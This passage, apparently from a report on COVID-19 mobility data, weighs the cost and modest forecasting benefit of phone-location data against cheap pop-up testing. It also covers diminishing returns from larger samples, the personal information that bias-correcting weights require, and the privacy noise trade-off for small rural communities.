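A health department would now have to pay for data like SafeGraph's, and for staff to clean and correct it. Since mobility data improved case forecasts only modestly and inconsistently, the same money might do more good elsewhere. *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding* describes a three-month pop-up testing programme in Ohio that cost less than $10,000 and could test up to 60 people at each four-hour event. That figure excludes the cost of the tests and the staff to give them, which partner organisations provided.

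Recording more people also brings diminishing returns. In the earlier example of a county with 2,000 residents, increasing the number of phones from 100 to 200 would double the number of people whose movements are recorded but reduce the standard error of the mobility index by only 29%, from 4.9 to 3.5 percentage points. If the new phones belonged to the same kinds of people as the old ones, the bias would not shrink.

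Better weights require more personal information. The Santiago correction uses each customer's income group, and BePop uses the places where each person spends the day. A company could calculate the weights itself and release only totals, but it would still have to hold or infer those details.

Because of privacy rules, accurate mobility data is hardest to publish for small communities. If Google had lowered its minimum for publishing a figure from 100 users to 25 and added the same noise, more rural places would have had figures, but the noise would have amounted to 26% of the smallest counts instead of 6%. Adding less noise would make the figures more useful but make it easier to learn about individuals, especially where only a few people make the same trip.
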